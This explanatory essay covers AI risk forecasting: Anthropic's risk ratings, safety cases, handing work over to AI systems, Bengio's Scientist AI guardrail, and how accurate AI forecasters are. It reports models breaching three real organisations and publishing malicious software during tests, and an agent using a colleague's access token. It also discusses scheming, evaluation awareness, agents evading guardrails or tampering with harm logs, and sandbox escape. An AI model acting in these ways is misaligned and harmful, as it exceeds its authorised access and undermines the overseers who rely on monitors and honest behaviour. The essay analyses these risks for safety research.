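### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic again called the risk "very low but not negligible" in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) also reviewed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June, called the risk very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic judged the risk for Claude Opus 5 to be "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*.

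According to Anthropic's risk report, Claude Mythos Preview nevertheless appeared to be the company's best-aligned model so far. A better-aligned model can still pose more risk if it is also more capable and so does more harm when it misbehaves. If serious misbehaviour becomes half as common but four times as damaging, the expected harm doubles.

On 30 July, six days after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured hacking tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The tests went back to April, so at least some of these events had already happened when Anthropic called the risk from Sonnet 5 and Opus 5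 very low.

Anthropic published its next general risk report on 14 August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also attributes the change to greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations".

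The incidents therefore did change the forecast. Anthropic's sentence about them doesn't specify whose incidents they were. Anthropic may have meant OpenAI's as well as its own, since OpenAI had disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack during the same weeks. Both companies made their disclosures before the August report was published but after 15 July, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives as the end of the period the report covers.

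Raising the estimate was reasonable because the break-ins at three organisations, though far from catastrophic, were evidence about whether Anthropic's tests and audits catch dangerous behaviour. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its audits have missed a serious problem, and that an incident like this is ten times as likely if they have. After such an incident, the developer should put that chance at 17%. If the rest of the argument stays the same, the part of the risk that depends on missed problems has grown more than eightfold. Anthropic's change of wording might reflect an increase of that size or a much smaller one.

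It is also unclear what decision the new rating changed. The August report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic did not plan to release, but Axios found that the company was not slowing development broadly. A commitment made in advance, such as stopping certain tests if the rating reached "low", would have tied the forecast to an action.

The same report shows why someone has to check that safeguards are running. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but according to The Next Web, they were not running on 133 million conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Any argument that relies on a safeguard fails if the safeguard is off, whether the risk is misuse by people, as in this case, or misalignment.

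Developers also have an interest in a reassuring verdict. METR has tried writing the assessment itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. If an outside body judges several companies by the same standard, a rating of "low" is at least more likely to mean the same thing for each of them.

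### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The pilot report on Opus 4 was close to one and is described that way in a footnote. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce a safety case before beginning a frontier training run, which would move the argument to before the model exists.

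The events of July make the earlier date attractive, because the models broke into other organisations during tests, and a safety case written just before release would have come too late. Carlsmith allowed for this possibility in 2021, calling it "unintentional deployment", in which a system gets out of training or testing and gains influence that nobody decided to give it.

An argument made before training has less evidence behind it. The developer can already test the isolation, the monitors and the procedure for stopping a run, but must forecast the new model's abilities and aims from smaller or earlier models. Such forecasts can miss sudden changes. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, a larger network abruptly adopted a strategy that smaller ones never used. A cautious developer would therefore base most of the argument on containment and specify in advance which results should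 halt the run.

Such a case would be easier to score than a verdict of "very low". The developer could state the probability that an agent will reach the internet during the run, and the range it expects for the model's hacking ability. Both outcomes would be known within months. With several runs a year across the industry, a regulator could begin to see which developers were too optimistic, if they reported every escape they found.

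### Handing the whole problem to AI systems

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers the most complete form of delegation. AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing the risks from AI and making strategic decisions, and people could no longer contain them if they turned out to be badly misaligned. Greenblatt regards this as hugely risky and would much prefer more time for safety work. But if developers are in a great hurry and can't get more time, he thinks it is probably the best option available.

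Such a step requires evidence that the systems are not scheming (secretly working against the people who rely on them). It also requires evidence that they are good at work nobody can easily check, such as deciding which safety problems matter most or whether a proposed solution is sound. This work takes technical skill and good judgement in areas where feedback is poor or absent. Greenblatt would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because he expects more capable ones to be harder to align and more likely to scheme.

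These first systems would not have to be perfect. Under Herrmann and colleagues' theorem, a principal should delegate every decision only to a system that is almost perfectly aligned, but Greenblatt hopes that good enough systems would improve the alignment and judgement of their successors. If each generation has a 2% chance of going wrong, the chance that none has gone wrong after ten generations is 82%. If the risk starts at 2% but halves with each generation, that chance is 96%. Greenblatt is fairly confident that some such self-correcting process exists, but less sure how good the first systems must be to start it.

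Keeping each generation safe also takes effort that could have gone into making it more capable. If a step in capability takes two months of work and the safety work for it takes half as long, the developer needs a one-month lead over less careful rivals. If the safety work takes ten times as long as the capability work, the developer needs a 20-month lead, unless its AI systems can slow those rivals down or persuade them to wait.

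Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance of success above 90% if the first handover goes well and the developer has about a month's lead. His discussion mostly assumes that someone has already ruled out scheming, and that the systems don't behave differently because they know they are being tested. The evaluation awareness in OpenAI's recent models makes the second assumption harder to meet. If these conditions had only a 50% chance of holding, and failure were certain otherwise, a 90% forecast would fall to 45%.

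This forecast would be even harder to score than Carlsmith's, because the decision would probably be made only once and the work to be judged is by definition hard for people to check. Developers could learn something from smaller handovers, which Greenblatt expects to become important long before the full one. For example, they could let AI systems settle a set of research questions while human experts keep working separately on a random sample of them. Comparing the answers would show how often the systems do worse than the experts, but only on questions that experts can still answer.

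## Asking an AI predictor what a delegated action will do

A risk report covers everything a model might do over months of use. An agent may take thousands of actions in that time, and a principal would ideally have a forecast for each one before it happens. People can't produce forecasts that fast, so Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants another AI system to do it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system Scientist AI. It would develop theories to explain data and would answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals of its own.

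Scientist AI could act as a guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes. It would consider the plausible readings of the principal's safety rules, estimate the chance that the action breaks the rules under at least one reading, and block the action if that chance is above a threshold. If the model that used a colleague's access token had been told to use only authorised logins, a strict reading would forbid using the token, while a loose one might allow any login found on the company's own system. The guardrail would block the action because it breaks the strict reading, and the agent would have to ask for permission.

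The 2025 paper proposes adapting existing language models for this job in the short term. It proposes training Scientist AI from scratch later, because existing models learn by imitating people and may pick up human goals.

### Training a predictor without goals

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal design. An ordinary language model learns what people tend to write next, so it may give a flattering answer when someone asks whether a plan is safe. The proposed Predictor would learn from records marked either as facts, such as measurements and proofs, or as things somebody said. For example, one record might be that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and that record would be true even though the Society's claim is false.

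The Predictor has to explain why people made the claims they did. A second component, the Explainer, proposes explanations, one of which is always that the claim is true, and the Predictor gives each a probability. A user can then ask how likely a plan is to be safe, rather than what someone would say about it.

The correct answer to each question is the Bayesian posterior,

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

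The Predictor's training loss is zero only when its answers match the probabilities of *y* given *x* obtained by updating broad starting beliefs *P*₀ on a dataset *D*ₙ of *n* records. The paper calls such answers honest because they depend on the starting beliefs and the data, not on the answers' consequences. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

Training must also ignore the consequences of the Predictor's own answers, a condition the paper calls consequence-invariance. If developers released several versions and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often, they would favor a version that influenced people to fulfill its forecasts. To avoid this, developers would train on a fixed dataset and choose between versions using only that data. Later events could be added to the training data for a future Predictor.

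### The guardrail rule and the safety theorem

The designers choose a harmful event *H*. For each answer or action, the guardrail compares the chance of *H* if it goes ahead with the chance if the guardrail withholds it:

Δ = logit *Q*(*H* | *c*, release) − logit *Q*(*H* | *c*, withhold)

Here *Q* is the Predictor's probability, *c* is the context, and logit *p* is log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], the logarithm of the odds. The guardrail blocks the action if Δ reaches a limit *α*.

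Raising the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.3% gives a Δ of 1.1, and so does raising it from 10% to 25%. The second increase adds 75 times as much risk, so a principal using the threshold rule would treat the two actions very differently. The rule also assumes that withholding is the safe choice, and the paper acknowledges that situations where inaction is risky need separate analysis.

A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, its answers would raise the log-odds of *H* over the whole deployment by more than a limit that the designers set. The main theorem is

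P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when untrained, randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by their loss. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any group. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion, the upper bound is 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

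The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the safety case depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. The paper concedes that nobody can compute either directly in practice. It argues that *C* should be small because training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users before large-scale harm occurs. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that would make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

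However, errors can have a common cause. If 1% of Predictors misunderstand one kind of manipulation, those Predictors might make all 10,000 errors, and the share would then be 1%. The tiny number depends on errors being independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. *R* would also be hard to check by experiment. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers could not sample enough good ones to count the dangerous ones.

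The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, misuse by people, or agents built around the Predictor. It also measures danger by the ideal posterior's forecasts, so the guarantee would not cover a hazard missing from the data. The paper lists requirements for sorting records into facts and claims but gives no finished algorithm. Its theorem is more useful for showing what would have to go wrong than for quantifying the risk.

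### Bounding harm when theories disagree

Evidence often fits several theories that give an action very different chances of causing harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote fails if only that member foresees the danger. Always following the most worried member is safe but lets a far-fetched theory block everything. Their solution accounts for each theory's plausibility.

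Let *τ* be a theory, *τ*\* the true one, *x* the proposed action and *D* the data. The cautious theory *τ̃* is the one with the highest value of

P(*τ* | *D*) × P(*H* | *x*, *τ*, *D*)

Given enough independent observations,

P(*H* | *x*, *τ*\*, *D*) ≤ P(*H* | *x*, *τ̃*, *D*)

The true chance of harm is no higher than the chance under the cautious theory. The result requires the true theory to have a starting probability above zero, and it doesn't specify how much data is enough.

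| | Plausibility | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Theory B | 10% | 40% | 4% |

The average chance of harm over the two theories is 4.9%, so a guardrail that applied a 5% limit to the average would allow the action. Theory B has the larger product of plausibility and chance of harm, so the bound is 40% and the guardrail blocks the action. If evidence lowers B's plausibility below about 2.4%, A becomes the cautious theory and the bound falls to 1%. That would be a serious underestimate if B were true, but with enough data a true theory's plausibility approaches 100%.

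An agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, the paper gives another bound, the highest chance of harm under any sufficiently plausible theory. The guardrail ranks the theories by plausibility and keeps each one whose plausibility is at least a fraction *α* (not the earlier limit) of the combined plausibility of itself and those ranked above it. If *α* is less than *δ* times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the bound never falls below the true chance of harm. If A and B started at 50% each, a 95% guarantee would require an *α* below 2.5%. With *α* at 2%, B would keep the bound at 40% until its plausibility fell below 2%.

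With more theories, the guarantee requires a smaller *α*, which makes the guardrail reject more actions. Bengio and colleagues tested this in a game where an agent chooses among ten options and any payoff above a limit causes an explosion. There were 1,024 theories of the payoffs, so a 95% guarantee required an *α* below about 0.005%. When *α* was very small, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. When *α* was near 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories. The game was easier than real use because the correct theory was always on the list.

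### Objections and replies

A system trained only to predict could still acquire aims. The 2025 paper argues against this on the grounds that a theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to describe, and the starting beliefs favour short theories. Under those beliefs, ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable. But a neural network only approximates the posterior, and it could develop a fault that none of the theories contain. The CoinRun agent learned an unintended goal from a correct reward, though the parallel is only partial because its training rewarded outcomes, which consequence-invariance forbids. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, and relies on the argument that dangerous errors would have to be coordinated.

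Harm is also hard to define. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand an optimiser looking for loopholes would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They propose describing harm in ordinary language and having the guardrail evaluate several interpretations at once. This helps with ambiguity, but an agent can still search for actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates, which the 2024 paper lists as an open problem. If the guardrail misses one harmful action in 1,000 and an agent tries 1,000 of them, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

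Some questions, such as whether someone intended to deceive, never get a definite answer that could be used to correct the Predictor. The 2026 paper assumes that the truth of such a claim has to fit many related records, including paraphrases, contradictions and measurements. It requires developers to test this assumption, for instance by checking whether a translated question gets the same answer. Such tests can catch inconsistency, but a Predictor that is consistently wrong could still pass them.

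An agent can tamper with the log of harmful events so that it no longer matches what happened. Until an agent does so, a theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when the log shows harm fit the data equally well, so more data can't distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories and counting the first act of tampering as a harm to be avoided.

Small risks can also add up over many steps. If an agent takes 100 steps that each raise the odds of harm by 5%, the odds grow 131-fold, so a 0.01% chance becomes 1.3%. In the explosion game, 25 actions with a 10% risk each would end in an explosion 93% of the time. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action. The 2026 paper suggests dividing a total risk budget among the steps, but leaves the details to future work. A principal also has to know roughly how many steps there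 will be.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it describes. Suppose an agent working unsupervised would fail 30% of the time, and the principal supervises more closely after a worse forecast, which lowers the failure rate by half the forecast figure. A forecast of 30% would then lead to a failure rate of 15%. The only accurate forecast would be 20%, because the added supervision would lower the failure rate by 10 percentage points, from 30% to 20%.

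Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. In this example the answer is 30%, which is correct for an unsupervised agent but isn't the risk the principal will face. The 2026 paper treats the release of a forecast as an action with effects of its own, and looks for a forecast *q* that satisfies

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*))

The term "do" means that someone brings the event about, as opposed to merely observing it.

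When publishing a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast may be accurate. For example, if depositors withdraw their money whenever a bank's published chance of failure is above 50%, forecasts of 5% and 95% might each come true if published. A predictor free to choose between them would be choosing what happens to the bank. Bengio and colleagues therefore give the choice to ordinary software with explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the less harmful forecast.

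There may also be no forecast that stays accurate once the principal acts on it. Suppose that a principal cancels any job with a forecast failure rate of 10% or more, and that the job would fail 20% of the time if it went ahead. A forecast of 20% stops the job, so nothing fails, while any forecast below 10% lets it go ahead and fail 20% of the time. The paper proposes releasing the forecast that comes closest to being consistent. For this decision, it would be more useful to ask how often the job would fail if the principal delegated it regardless of the forecast.

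### Why delegation is a causal question

A record of past delegations doesn't directly show what a delegated action will do, because principals delegate the jobs they expect to go well. Suppose a company has 60 routine jobs, on which an agent fails 2% of the time, and 40 hard ones, on which it would fail 30% of the time. The company delegates only the routine jobs, so its records show a failure rate of 2%, which is P(failure | delegated). If it delegated all 100 jobs, the rate would be 13.2%, which is P(failure | do(delegate)).

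A predictor with data on which jobs are hard can allow for the difference, but it has no record of the agent doing the hard ones. If managers chose jobs on hunches they never wrote down, even the records for one kind of job will be misleading. The 2026 paper requires the Predictor to answer "do" questions and proposes training it on examples of them. This ensures that the Predictor answers the right question, but doesn't supply the missing evidence.

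Decision markets have the same problem. The economist Robin Hanson proposed them as a way to choose between policies. Traders bet on what will happen if an organisation takes a certain decision, and their bets are cancelled if it doesn't. The organisation compares the prices for its options and picks the one that traders expect to turn out best.

Suppose a company will deploy an agent only if private tests go well, and traders think there is a 50% chance that they will. The chance of serious harm from deployment is 1% after good tests and 9% after bad ones. Traders know that their bets will count only if the tests go well, so the market price implies a 1% chance of harm. If the board read this price as the effect of deployment and committed to deploying regardless of the test results, it would face a 5% risk.

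The proposed remedy is to make some decisions at random. If the company makes 10% of its decisions by coin flip, and bets count only in those cases, the price should move to 5%. If bets counted after every deployment, the price would reach only 1.4%, because most deployments would still come after good test results.

Randomising means sometimes acting against the evidence, so it is hardest to use for the most dangerous delegations. In this example, one decision in 40 would be to deploy an agent that had failed its tests. A company might accept that for small coding jobs whose results it can undo, but would be very unlikely to accept it for a model that could break out of its sandbox.

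### How accurate AI forecasters are

Language models have become much better forecasters in a few years. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites a 2023 test in which GPT-4 could not significantly beat a forecaster who always says 50%. Much of the later evidence comes from ForecastBench, which compares models with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the gap had shrunk to 0.017 and projected that models would catch up in November 2026, give or take about a year.

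In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that AI models probably already predicted as well as superforecasters on the benchmark. The superforecasters had last made predictions for it in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute warned that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

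Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, disputes the claim. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on questions taken from forecasting platforms, compared with 0.059 for the best AI system in April 2026. The company also argues, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that so many AI systems enter that one is likely to beat the human score by luck, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post points out that the human score has an advantage too, because it is the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

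Some of the models' accuracy also comes from other forecasters, because entrants receive the current market price on many ForecastBench questions. A model predicting the outcome of a new delegation has no such price to copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it.

According to *Save 2050* (2026), AI systems in open tournaments beat the public and roughly match active human forecasters, but trail the best professional teams. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which reviews 11 analyses, finds that statistical noise or leaked answers could still explain claims of parity with superforecasters. Leaks are a particular risk when researchers test a model on past events, because its web searches may turn up the result.

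Matching human experts is also less impressive when the questions are about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters improved less with practice. AI models have also done poorly at predicting the results of AI experiments. On Chen and colleagues' questions about the effects of fine-tuning, leading models given only the question and sample data did at best moderately better than guessing.

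### From tournament questions to dangerous delegations

A good average Brier score is weak evidence that a model forecasts rare disasters well, because the score barely penalises errors about them. A model could match superforecasters overall and still estimate a 1% risk at 0.1%. A principal who accepts at most a 0.5% risk would then go ahead when they shouldn't.

Benchmark questions also differ from questions about delegated actions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench includes questions such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, whereas Good Judgment's clients bring new problems with little data. An agent trying to get past a guardrail might also choose actions that exploit the forecaster's mistakes, which footballers don't do.

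The Scientist AI design partly handles unfamiliar cases. The Predictor's probabilities become unreliable when a situation is almost impossible under its theories, so Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail reject the action or refer it to a person. This is sensible for occasional odd requests, but an agent doing truly new work would trigger the guardrail often, and the person who received each case would have to forecast the outcome without the Predictor's help.

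Developers could measure a predictor's accuracy on delegation more directly by having it forecast what their own agents will do in contained tests, such as whether an agent will try to leave its sandbox. They could score the forecasts over hundreds of runs and include tasks chosen at random, which would make the results less biased than existing records. The scores would still not cover dangerous actions that developers are unwilling to let an agent attempt in a test.
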